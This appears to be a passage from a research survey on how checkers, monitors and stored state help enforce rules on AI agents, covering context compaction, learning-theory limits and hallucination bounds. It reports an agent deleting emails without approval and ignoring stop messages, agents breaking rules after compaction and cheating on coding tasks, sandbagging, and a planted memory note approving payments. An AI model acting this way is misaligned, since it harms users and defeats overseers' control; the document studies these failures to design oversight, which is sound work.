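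A checker or a generator can recognise some secrets, such as a card number, on sight, so single examples should be enough for those. The table places leaked secrets under stored state because of cases like the "Team Reference Sheet", where a judge can identify the restriction only by checking a list. Checking a spending limit requires a stored total and sometimes a record of the task. *Sapien* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents, was designed for cases in which the same payment is a proper refund under one task and theft under another, where the user asked only for a summary of an inbox.

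Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, show how a monitor can carry such state compactly. After each event it rewrites the rule into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy. With □ for "from now on", rule C starts as:

□(revoke → □¬send)

Ordinary work leaves the formula unchanged. A revocation shortens it to □¬send ("from now on, send nothing"), and a later email turns it into "false", which signals a violation. Until then, the monitor stores one of two formulas, which is equivalent to storing the single extra bit. A language model can label the events while exact logic rewrites the formula, but the verdict is guaranteed only if the labels are correct.

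Several agents can do harm together through actions that are ordinary on their own. For example, one agent might read a payroll file and another might email a summary outside the firm without having seen where the figures came from. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a control system for groups of agents, addresses this by keeping a shared history and checking each action against it.

Detecting misuse split across accounts also requires a shared record. Showing the assistant other customers' conversations would breach their privacy, and the assistant might repeat them, so a separate checker has to hold the record. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an account with hundreds of queries is easier to judge than a single query because it provides more evidence.

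Anthropic defines deceiving someone as attempting to create false beliefs that they have not agreed to and would not agree to if they understood what was happening. A judge who sees only a model's words can therefore suspect deception, but needs evidence about the attempt to confirm it. A grader that catches only some lies also rewards the ones it misses. To tell whether a model behaves differently under test, a judge needs evidence of how it behaves in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares its artificial scenarios with coding sessions collected from the institute's own work.

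### How well the scheme covers a published list

Twelve behaviours chosen to illustrate a scheme will naturally fit it. Petrova and Burden's list of 37 is a fairer test, because they compiled it for another purpose. Roughly three-quarters fall into a row of the table or close to one. "Goal stability" resembles drift, for example, "consistency" across interactions needs compared runs, and "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming in evaluations, belongs with different conduct under test. Eight fit badly:

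- "Robustness" and "prefill attacks" (in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply) describe kinds of pressure, and any behaviour in the table could fail under them.
- "Autonomy" and "appropriate autonomy" concern when to act and when to ask. Both too much and too little are faults, and the right amount depends on what the user wants.
- "Tool use safety" covers too much, from one destructive command to a budget that runs over weeks.
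- "Emotional exploitation" and "epistemic manipulation" depend partly on what happens to the user, which may never appear in any record.
- "Reward hacking" depends on what the designer of a score meant it to measure. Sometimes the task makes that obvious and sometimes only the designer could say.

The list has gaps too, with no entries for spending limits, unequal treatment of people or misuse split across several accounts. These gaps are understandable, since Petrova and Burden selected behaviours that can be measured in conversations and had a judge score each scenario from its transcript.

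The same method limits what some of their scores can show. The 24 models averaged 4.83 out of 5 on "evaluation awareness". Petrova and Burden interpret this as evidence that models reliably avoid gaming evaluations, though they acknowledge that the scenarios may be too easy. Harder scenarios would not be enough to show this, by the reasoning behind question 4, because every transcript would still come from a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioural tests in general leave behaviour outside the tested conditions unmeasured.

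Petrova and Burden also found that models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, and that a single factor accounted for 60% of the variation in scores. They suggest that training on one behaviour may therefore improve others. If improvement spreads that easily, it matters less which class a behaviour belongs to. Another explanation they offer is that developers train all the behaviours in similar ways. Because all the scores came from transcripts of single scenarios, we can't tell from the correlation whether behaviour that such transcripts hide improves too.

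### When logs and memory change the class

The main objection to the scheme is that the same behaviour can move between classes. In one test session for *NEXUS* (2026), a monitor for tool-using agents, an agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it and then sends the contents to an outside address. When the monitor judged each turn separately, it missed every critical turn in sessions like this. After its designers added a record of the session, it caught them all. They also wrote the rules and the test sessions, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the monitor would perform elsewhere. Still, adding the record changed how much a judge had to see at one time, although the behaviour stayed the same.

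Formal results support this. The extra bit turned rule C from a global property into a local one. Similarly, treating two runs as one turned a comparison between them into a single check on the combined run, and *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) gives the result for any fixed number of runs.

The objection is correct. A behaviour's class depends on the whole system, including the rule, what the generator sees and what the judge sees. "Spending limits need stored state" is shorthand for a claim about assistants with no memory between sessions. If software displays the day's total before each payment, following rule B only requires adding two visible numbers, and single examples should be enough to teach it. Testing the predictions therefore requires describing the system before the experiment. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a failed prediction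 by pointing to a log that nobody had mentioned.

On this view, two seemingly opposed positions are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends on context that a model often lacks, so defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes careful judgement. The four questions are one way to make that choice, and a developer can change the answer by adding a log or a memory.

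Moving a behaviour to an easier class requires somebody to build the record, keep it complete and protect it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that when an agent has persistent memory, one interaction can influence its actions long after the original context has gone. An attacker who plants a false note such as "the owner has approved all payments to this supplier" may benefit from it weeks later. The paper recommends restricting who can write to the memory, recording where each entry came from and verifying doubtful entries before they affect important actions.

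Records also help less when a judge distrusts the generator than when the judge lacks facts. If the generator writes its own log, a judge who doubts the generator has to doubt the log too. Certificates avoid this problem for exact rules such as rule C, but nothing comparable is known for deception. A generator can misreport what it took to be true without contradicting anything else in the run.

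## Can a generator keep a rule that spans more than it can see?

A language model sees only the text in its context window, which has a maximum length. When a rule links events further apart than that, the generator has the same disadvantage as a judge with a short window. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this disadvantage for a generator, using an artificial language simple enough for exact proofs, and proves that a very small memory removes it.

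### A text with a hidden tree behind it

Each text in the language comes from a hidden tree in which every node has d children, down to a depth of h. The top node has one of q colours, chosen at random, and each child has a random colour that differs from its parent's. The text is the bottom row of colours (the leaves), read from left to right, so its length n is d^h.

A text is valid if at least one colouring of the tree fits it. Suppose there are three colours and each node has four children. If four sibling leaves are red, red, blue and red, their parent must be green. If they are red, blue, green and red, no colour is left for the parent, so the text is invalid.

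The same restriction applies at higher levels, where four sibling nodes may not use all three colours between them because their parent would have none left. The leaves below each sibling can form a valid fragment even when the whole text is invalid. Gaitonde and colleagues compare this to a program whose functions all compile separately but not together.

Suppose a generator writes one fragment at a time and sees only the fragment before it. That fragment usually reveals the colour at its top. If the colour is red, the next sibling in the true language is red half the time, and blue or green a quarter of the time each. A well-trained generator reproduces these odds, so every neighbouring pair looks right, but it cannot see the colours of earlier siblings. If every fragment reveals its top colour, about 28% of groups of four siblings will break the rule by containing all three colours. A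 text of 4,096 leaves, written in fragments of 16, has 64 such groups, and the chance that none of them breaks the rule is less than one in a billion. In practice some fragments leave their top colour open, which makes the chance higher but still tiny.

Gaitonde and colleagues prove a general version. If each node has d children and d exceeds roughly q(log q + log log q + 1), where q is the number of colours, a generator whose context falls short of the whole text almost certainly writes an invalid one. This holds even if the context covers one of the d main branches, so the context has to grow in proportion to n. The result is near certain only for large numbers of colours, and the guarantee strengthens slowly as that number grows. With 1,000 colours, the proof shows only that the chance of a valid text is at most about 14%. This bound is loose for long texts, because the proof relies on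 a contradiction in a single group of siblings and a long text has many such groups.

### A note of 22 bits

But a generator that can keep a private note between fragments can produce the language exactly, however short its context. The note's size needs to grow only with log n. It records the colours on the path from the top of the tree to the current position, and which child comes next at each level. After finishing a fragment, the generator goes back up the path to the nearest node with children still to write, and gives the next child a colour different from that node's. The colours of the earlier siblings no longer matter, because the parent's colour was settled before any of them.

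With three colours, four children per node and six levels, the note takes about 22 bits for a text of 4,096 colours. Adding a level makes the text four times as long but lengthens the note by less than four bits.

The researchers tested this case (d=4, h=6, q=3) on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They generated at least 1,000 texts per model and had a program search for a tree that fitted each one. The valid rate is the share of texts that have such a tree. Models with short contexts and no note had a valid rate close to zero, while models with the note almost always wrote valid texts. The theorem concerns large numbers of colours and does not strictly cover three, so the experiment is separate evidence.

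In the same study's second language, every text is valid. Each node is +1 or −1 and usually copies its parent, so a whole text tends to lean one way. Without a note, the leanings of distant fragments partly cancel out, which the researchers compare to a long, ambiguous answer to a yes/no question. Models with a note and a context of only 64 tokens stayed close to the true language over texts of 6,561 values. A short context can therefore weaken a general tendency, such as a consistent tone, without producing any single error that a judge could identify.

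Training a generator to follow a global rule is therefore possible, provided the generator can carry the state the rule requires. Rule C, which forbids sending anything after the user revokes access, requires only one bit of state. The assistant could keep it as a line in its working notes, such as "access revoked: yes".

The experiment made the task easier for the generator, though. The researchers computed the correct notes and wrote them into the training texts, so the models had to learn how to update and use a note, but not what to record in it. Also, unlike a certificate, a note has no checker to catch a false entry, so the generator continues from the error.

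### Facts that never arrive

A note can hold only facts that reached the generator at some point. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a measure of how much is missing. Let X be everything the generator sees and Y the right output. The "reliability ceiling" of the task is:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y), the entropy of Y, is the average number of bits it takes to specify the right output. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is how many of those bits X supplies. Suppose the office assistant has to pay a bill and write a covering note, and the right output depends on three things:

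- Which of four suppliers to pay (2 bits). The request names the supplier.
- Whether the payment fits under the daily cap (1 bit). Only a ledger that the assistant cannot see shows this.
- Whether the note should be warm or formal (1 bit). Readers disagree, and neither answer is correct.

If all 16 combinations are equally likely, H(Y) is 4 bits. The request supplies 2 of them, so R* is 0.5.

Majumdar proves that no generator's output can contain a share of the information larger than R*. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that computing something from X cannot add information about Y that X lacks. A larger model or more training data does not raise this limit.

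Majumdar splits the shortfall, 1 − R*, into a part caused by missing context that someone could supply and a part caused by ambiguity that nobody could resolve. Each part is 0.25 in the example. Showing the assistant the ledger raises the ceiling to 0.75, and no other context can raise it further. The split is harder to measure for a real task, and Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly.

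The ceiling limits information, not the success rate. If frauds are rare, an assistant that never refuses anyone is right nearly every time, although its answers contain no information about who is committing one. This difference matters for rule E, on fraud assembled through several accounts. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for an invoice template, and ten of them are assembling a fraud. R* is zero for this request because the assistant cannot distinguish the two groups when their messages are identical. Training can change how often the assistant refuses, but a 30% refusal rate would stop about three of the fraudsters and turn away 297 honest people. Real requests may contain hints that help distinguish the groups, and training can teach a model to use them, but it cannot supply information that the requests lack.

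By Majumdar's definition, this gap is closable, because the missing facts exist in other sessions and account records, even if only a separate checker can have them for privacy reasons.

### Checking a text before it is finished

Majumdar also examines when it helps to check a text while the generator is still writing it. His tool is the "dependency kernel", a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the output:

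K(t, t′) = I(yₜ; yₜ′ | all other tokens, X)

Each entry measures how much one token reveals about another, given the prompt and the rest of the text. He argues that most large entries in program code link nearby tokens, because brackets and types depend on what is close to them, while rhyme and tone in a poem link distant ones. Measurements on five public datasets roughly fit this, but they cover only 32 tokens of each text and use a simpler measure that ignores the rest of the text.

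Majumdar's Proposition 7 assumes a perfect checker that inspects the unfinished text from time to time, replaces any faulty beginning with a correct one and never makes the text worse. With such a checker, earlier mistakes cause no more new mistakes at any step than they would without it. Majumdar concludes that checks help most when dependencies are short, because a fault then shows up close to where it began. In a poem, a checker cannot judge whether a line rhymes until the line it should rhyme with has been written.

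A checker can enforce a safety rule even when the events it links are far apart. If an email is forbidden because permission was revoked thousands of steps earlier, a checker that stores one bit, recording the revocation, can catch the email as it is sent. An early check fails when the verdict depends on later text, but the verdict on a violation of a safety property, in the formal sense, never does.

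The proposition assumes a perfect checker. No real checker is perfect, and one that also rewrites text could introduce errors of its own. Majumdar also assumes that later text never undoes an error. This fits payments and sent emails, but not drafts or code, which an agent can test and rewrite.

Long runs show how much this second assumption matters. If one token in 10,000 were an irreparable, fatal error, a run of 300,000 tokens would have about a one in ten trillion chance of succeeding. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that work through several hundred thousand tokens in a run, and the better ones still earned about 60% of the marks for re-implementing research papers. Either fatal errors are far rarer than one in 10,000 tokens, or the agents repair most of their mistakes.

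The proposition also shows only that an upper limit on the chance of an acceptable text goes up, not that the chance itself does.

### Rules that fade inside the window

Three of the four models that Salle and colleagues tested accept about a million tokens, enough to hold many whole sessions. Once the window holds the entire run, the impossibility result for the colouring language no longer applies. But a longer window still contains nothing from other accounts, and a rule can lose its effect while it is still in the window.

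In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a policy file early in a debugging conversation. The file contained three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included the incident number every time. Three other models had detailed records. Two showed a similar pattern, and the third, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules in 363 trials.

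The conversations never exceeded about 35,000 tokens, a small part of a modern context window. Gamage attributes the decline to the growing volume of text, which draws the model's attention away from the policy. The model may also have kept including the incident number because each response that contained one gave it another example to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition provides no such example. An operator who checked only for the incident number would have missed the decline.

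The prohibitions were about formatting, and the last request was for a long incident report, which is often written with bullet points. The decline could be much smaller for rules such as "never reveal a password", since developers train models far more on secrecy than on punctuation.

### What summaries leave out

Agents rarely keep a whole long session in view. Before the context window fills up, the surrounding software has a model summarise the session and deletes the original text, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems often compact well before the window is full, because models perform worse as the text grows. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that some systems compact at fixed intervals, whatever the agent is doing. Longer windows therefore make compaction less frequent but don't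 eliminate it.

A summary serves the same purpose as the 22-bit note in the colouring language. In theory it can be very short, as long as it contains the right facts.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox, she wrote in an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog. But her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. The agent also ignored several new messages telling it to stop. The lost instruction cannot explain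 that, because Yue sent those messages after the compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times with an open-weight model. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. These unauthorised deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it (8%).

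*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same overall rate in a broader test of seven models. In each session, Chen gave a model a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and then asked it to do something that would break the rule. No model broke a rule that was still in view. After one compaction, the models broke 30% of the rules, compared with 47% when Chen never gave them the rule. In a sample of 81 compacted sessions, they broke none of the 18 rules that remained in the summary and 40% of the 63 that did not. Chen deliberately set tight length limits on the summaries, so the 30% probably overstates the risk in systems that allow longer ones.

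Some of the models' apparent compliance came from their summaries. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of a set of company rules when it worked from its own summaries, but 53% when it worked from summaries written by another model, DeepSeek-V4.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models already tend to follow, such as not disclosing personal data. A model keeps what it learned in training even when a rule is deleted from its context. A firm could therefore train its permanent policies into a model, but it could not do the same for the fact that a user revoked access ten minutes ago.

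Stronger models lose instructions too. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three and the tenth about two, although the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Losses varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73. Task scores mostly held up because the agents could reread their work from files, but the rules existed only in the text that the summaries replaced. The lost rules did not explain the cheating, however, since it began before the first summary.

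The same researchers examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues report that only 17% were kept on average, but they inserted a single instruction into about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated text and used mainly smaller models to summarise it.

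### Storing the rule separately

Both sets of rule-breaking experiments tested a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Chen's software kept the rule outside the summary and reinserted it after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero, while the agents still completed 99% of permitted tasks. Wang and colleagues had the user repeat the instruction after compaction, which reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. The repair may have worked less well there because some summaries already described the task as deleting emails, which conflicted with the repeated instruction. These results fit both the prediction that a stored record closes most of the gap and the warning that a generator may ignore the record.

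Copying the original words is enough for a rule that never changes, but Yue's instruction was meant to lapse once she gave permission. Software that kept inserting it after that would make the agent refuse work she had approved. The record therefore needs one more bit to show whether she has given permission, and something has to update that bit correctly when she does.

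## What does a checker add to learning from examples?

Suppose that a string of 20 bits is acceptable only if every bit is 0, and that a generator picks each bit by tossing a fair coin. A system that checks only complete strings needs 2^20 tries on average, which is about a million strings and 21 million coin tosses. A process checker judges an unfinished string by whether some acceptable ending still exists, so it rejects a 1 as soon as the generator writes it, and the generator tosses again. Each bit then takes two tosses on average, and the whole string takes about 40.

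This example comes from *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studies how much work a checker can save.

### Searching with a checker

In this setting, an algorithm can request a next token from the generator after any text, any number of times. It must produce a string that meets some constraint and that the generator has at least a small chance of writing. The number of calls to the generator measures how much work this takes.

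Even a simple constraint can require an enormous search. Suppose a 20-bit string must contain an even number of ones. The generator picks the first 19 bits by coin toss, then picks the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret 19-bit sequence, when it makes the number even. The generator's answers give no hint of the secret sequence until the algorithm tries it, so the algorithm has to search through 524,288 candidates, and each extra bit doubles that number. A process checker helps only if it has information about what the generator can still write. A checker that uses only the constraint would pass every unfinished string, because the right last bit could always make the number of ones even.

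The second obstacle is computational. Suppose the office assistant has to choose invoices from a long list so that they add up to exactly a given sum. Anyone can check a proposed set by adding it up, but finding one is NP-hard, which means that any method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method. A process checker would reduce the task to checking, once or twice per invoice, whether the choices so far can still lead to the right total. But this check is as hard as the original problem. The huge saving in the coin example depends on a process checker that takes almost no computation, and not every constraint has one.

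Real process checkers are also imperfect. Botta and colleagues trained a small transformer to write balanced brackets, then gave it unusual openings on which it made mistakes. Their checker was a single-layer probe trained on only 792 examples. When the probe flagged an error, software erased the last few tokens and replaced them with the generator's most probable choices, up to four times per string. On 10,000 new openings, this reduced errors from about 462 to 200. With a sampling method that already left out improbable tokens, errors fell from 240 to 179.

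They then had CodeLlama, an open code-writing model, write test cases for a function that adds an item to a list. The share of requested cases that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. The 66.0% figure has a standard error of about four points, so part of the gain may be chance. With a checker that had the exact rules built in, the share reached only 71.9%, which suggests that the generator had become the limiting factor.

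Checking token by token can also change how often the system gives each permitted answer. Suppose a system generates random two-bit strings, and a string is acceptable if it contains at least one 0. If the system rejects whole strings, 00, 01 and 10 each appear a third of the time. If it rejects single bits, 10 appears half the time, because every string that begins with 1 must end in 0. This does no harm if the user needs only one good answer, but it could matter for a rule about averages over many runs, such as inviting equal shares of men and women to interview.

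### Why a grader can be easier to learn

The invoice problem has a large generation–verification gap, meaning that producing a good output is much harder than recognising one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this gap explains a puzzle about training.

Developers often start with pairs of outputs in which someone has marked the better one. They can train the generator directly, so that the better output in each pair becomes more probable than the worse one. Or they can first train a grader on the pairs, then train the generator on the grader's scores for new outputs it writes. Because the grader learns from the same pairs, it cannot add information about people's preferences. This follows from the data processing inequality, which also sets Majumdar's reliability ceiling. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same generator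 under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and a grader and generator that can represent the same set of preferences.

In practice, the two-stage method works better. The researchers compared the methods on a summarising task, using the same starting model, data and training algorithm. In the two-stage version, the grader ranked 25 new summaries of each text, and the generator trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as judge, the two-stage summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

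Their explanation is that a simple grader takes fewer examples to learn than the behaviour it grades. In their maze example, a grader only has to learn that a path should reach the goal without passing through a wall, while a generator that learns directly needs examples of the right direction at every point. The generator can then use the grader to find those directions by trial and error. This second stage therefore searches only among generators that score best under some simple grader, instead of among all possible generators.

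If this is right, the advantage should disappear when grading is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing one much simpler. The two-stage method gained about one point at most.
- They scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a particular human summary. To grade well, a model would have to know the human summary, and then it could simply write it. The two-stage method gained nothing.

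The researchers also found that a grader much smaller than the generator picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size. With unlimited examples, the advantage should disappear even on ordinary summaries, because the pairs would show the generator what to do in every situation. The experiments came nowhere near that point, as the advantage stayed roughly constant when the researchers varied the amount of data. The experiments also weakened several rival explanations. For example, nearly tripling the number of texts the generator practised on barely helped. This is good evidence for one task and one family of small open models, but it does not show how large the advantage is for safety rules.

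For the office assistant, the gap in difficulty between grading and following a rule probably varies by rule. Rule B, the daily cap, is simple to grade, but the assistant still has to plan which bills to pay and when. Under rule D, judging which applicants are alike may be most of the work for both the grader and the assistant, so the gap would be small.

### Learning from good examples alone

Pairs contain bad outputs as well as good ones, but *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies what a generator can learn from good examples alone. The paper uses "language" for any set of strings and describes a game between a learner and an opponent who both know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The opponent secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner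 must write a new string from the same language, and nobody tells it whether it succeeded. The learner generates "in the limit" if it makes no mistakes after some point.

In a simple case with integers instead of strings, the candidates are "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on without end, plus "all integers". The learner can always write a positive integer larger than any it has seen, and that integer belongs to every candidate.

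Naming the language is much harder than generating from it. The opponent shows numbers from −1 up until the learner names "from −1 up", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The opponent then shows −2 and waits for "from −2 up", and so on. If this continues forever, the opponent has shown every integer, so the answer was "all integers" and the learner has named a wrong language infinitely often. The computer scientist Mark Gold proved in 1967 that naming the language is impossible in general, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating from it is possible for every list of candidate languages.

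Their learner succeeds partly by being cautious, and it may end up writing strings from an ever narrower part of the language, much as the integer learner never writes a negative number. The theorem also doesn't limit how many examples the learner may need. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) studied that number in a later paper, also called *Language Generation in the Limit*. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets, no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples, even with only two candidate languages. For languages that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, the number can grow double-exponentially with the number of candidates. It still grows exponentially for languages defined by counting short substrings, which are closely related to the window-checkable properties. A property can therefore be easy to check and still take an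 impractical number of examples to learn in the worst case.

The result is more encouraging if we count mistakes. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, prove that a learner with a finite list of candidates can keep its total number of mistakes to the base-2 logarithm of the list's length. With 1,000 candidates, that is at most nine. But a mistake can come very late. If two candidates share a million strings, the opponent can show only those strings for a million steps, and the learner can avoid mistakes by generating only those strings too. Its next string may then be wrong. A long run without mistakes therefore doesn't show that the learner will make no more, which matters if a mistake could be an irreversible payment.

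### When some of the strings are harmful

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second secret language, which contains the harmful strings. The harmful language may overlap with the target language, since a string can be fluent and relevant but still dangerous. The opponent reveals examples from both languages and labels each one "target" or "harmful". The learner must write new strings that are in the target language but not in the harmful one. If there are no such strings, or only finitely many, it must eventually refuse to write anything.

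This small change makes the problem impossible in general. For example, suppose the target language is all integers, and the harmful language is either all integers or all integers from −n up, for some unknown n. If the harmful examples so far go down to −1, the learner must eventually write something lower, say −50, because it may be safe. The opponent then reveals harmful numbers down to −50, and the learner must eventually go lower again. If this never ends, every integer was harmful and the learner should have stopped, but it has written harmful numbers infinitely often.

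Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove more generally that safe generation is at least as hard as identifying a language from examples. A learner could use a safe generator to compare two candidate languages by treating one as the target and the other as harmful. If there is nothing safe to generate, the first candidate is contained in the second. The learner could order the candidates by repeating this comparison, and the smallest one consistent with the examples would eventually be the correct language. The paper extends the proof to a looser version in which the generator may write anything when no safe output remains, so the difficulty does not come only from having to know when to refuse.

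Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method fails here because a string labeled "target" may still be harmful. The right candidate always fits the examples in their original game, but in the safe version a string may appear as part of the target before it appears as harmful, so the correct set of safe strings can seem to conflict with the examples seen so far.

The theorem covers the hardest lists of candidates and an opponent that chooses the order of the examples. Safe generation may still be possible in other cases, and training data does not usually come from such an opponent. For practice, the theorem shows only that the guarantee that a learner will eventually write only acceptable strings does not extend to cases where some of those strings are harmful.

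A checker that recognised every harmful string would prevent the worst outcome. In the integer example, it would block each harmful number before anyone saw it, though the system might still search forever for a safe one.

### What a perfect checker cannot do

In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the checker is perfect but covers only part of what users want. Their case is mathematics, where proof-checking software can confirm that a statement is valid but not that it is worth proving. A script they wrote produced an equation that involves the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function, among other things, but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2. The software confirmed it at once.

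In their model, the generator can use the checker to test whether any statement is valid, but it learns which statements are valuable only from examples. If its goal is to write all the remaining valuable statements and nothing else, the checker stops helping once the generator has learned which statements are valid, because the checker accepts trivial theorems as well as deep ones.

A looser goal is to cover every valuable statement without ever writing an invalid one. This is always possible with the checker, because the system can list all the valid statements. Li and colleagues prove that, for some collections of languages, no generator can succeed without it. The checker does not identify which statements are valuable, but it filters out the invalid ones, so the only unwanted statements left are valid ones with no value.

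It is hard for a generator to avoid trivial statements without missing valuable ones. Suppose the existing literature contains a share α of the valuable statements. For one family of languages, a generator that writes only finitely many trivial statements can be guaranteed to cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones. If it may write infinitely many, the best guarantee rises to 1 − α/2, even if trivial statements become a vanishing share of its output. When α is 40%, guaranteed coverage rises from 20% to 80%. This part of the result holds with or without a checker.

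Rule C forbids the office assistant from sending anything after the user revokes access. A perfect checker for this rule would block every email it forbids, but could not identify which emails are worth sending. An assistant that sent nothing would also pass, so the assistant has to learn what is useful from examples or grades.

### How errors in generating and classifying are linked

The results so far concern worst cases and unlimited time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, instead relate two error rates that have definite values for any given model. They divide plausible outputs into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Their inequality is:

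err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is its error rate on the question "is it valid?" (the "iiv"). The test mixes valid text from the training distribution with randomly chosen errors, half and half. The model counts as answering "valid" if it gives the output a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of errors.
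- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes outputs above the 1/|E| threshold and how often those outputs occur in the training distribution.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 20% of the test and δ is 0.01, it must give a wrong date at least 38% of the time.

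A model that seldom writes errors and has a small δ must therefore also be a good classifier, though good classification does not guarantee good generation. In this sense, writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, when a model first learns to predict a large body of text. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the outputs above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the difference. They also estimate a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

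Later training can escape the bound. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large. Whether training moves a model toward this behavior depends on how its answers are graded. The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always had a better expected score. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is, say, 90% confident, and giving 1 point for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". Guessing then improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

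The inequality also suggests why a model should not be the only checker of its own output. The classifier in the inequality labels an output valid if the model gives it enough probability, so it misses the errors the model is most likely to make. A separate checker can do better, but only if it has information the generator lacked, such as a database of birthdays or labels from someone who knows the correct dates.

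### Checkers have to learn too

Unless the rule is exact enough for a program to check, someone has to train the checker, and it may run into the same limits as the generator. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that it does when it learns only from correct examples.

Karbasi and colleagues study a detector that must decide whether a model ever writes anything false. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can test whether a given statement is among the model's possible outputs. It succeeds if its answer is correct from some point on. They prove that this is possible for exactly those collections of languages that a learner can identify from examples.

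An example with integers shows why. Suppose the model can write any integer, and the true ones are either all integers from −n up, for some n, or all integers. If the detector keeps seeing nothing below −1, it must eventually conclude that the model writes falsehoods. The opponent then reveals that −2 is true and waits for the detector to reach the same conclusion again. If this continues forever, every integer is true, and the detector has been wrong about the model infinitely often.

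Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection, provided that someone eventually labels every statement true or false. In the integer example, the detector can classify the model as truthful until it receives a number labelled false, which proves that the model writes falsehoods.

This is compatible with the result of Anastasopoulos and colleagues, whose learner also sees labelled harmful examples, because the other label means something different in each setting. Karbasi and colleagues' detector gets a final verdict on every statement, while a string labelled "target" in the safe-generation game may still turn out to be harmful. For a developer, this means that someone still has to judge separately whether an answer approved as helpful is safe.

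The objection applies to a checker trained only on good behaviour, which has no general advantage over the generator. A checker trained on labelled mistakes has extra information, although the developer could also train the generator on those labels. The checker may still be worth building, because Swamy and colleagues found that a grader can be easier to learn than the behaviour it grades.

### Which results call for a checker in use?

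Several of these results support using a checker during training but give no reason to keep it afterwards. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the grader was no longer in use when the summaries were compared, and the generator kept the improvement. Scoring that stops rewarding guesses also acts through training. Karbasi and colleagues' result is about what a checker must learn from, so it applies both to a grader used in training and to a monitor used afterwards.

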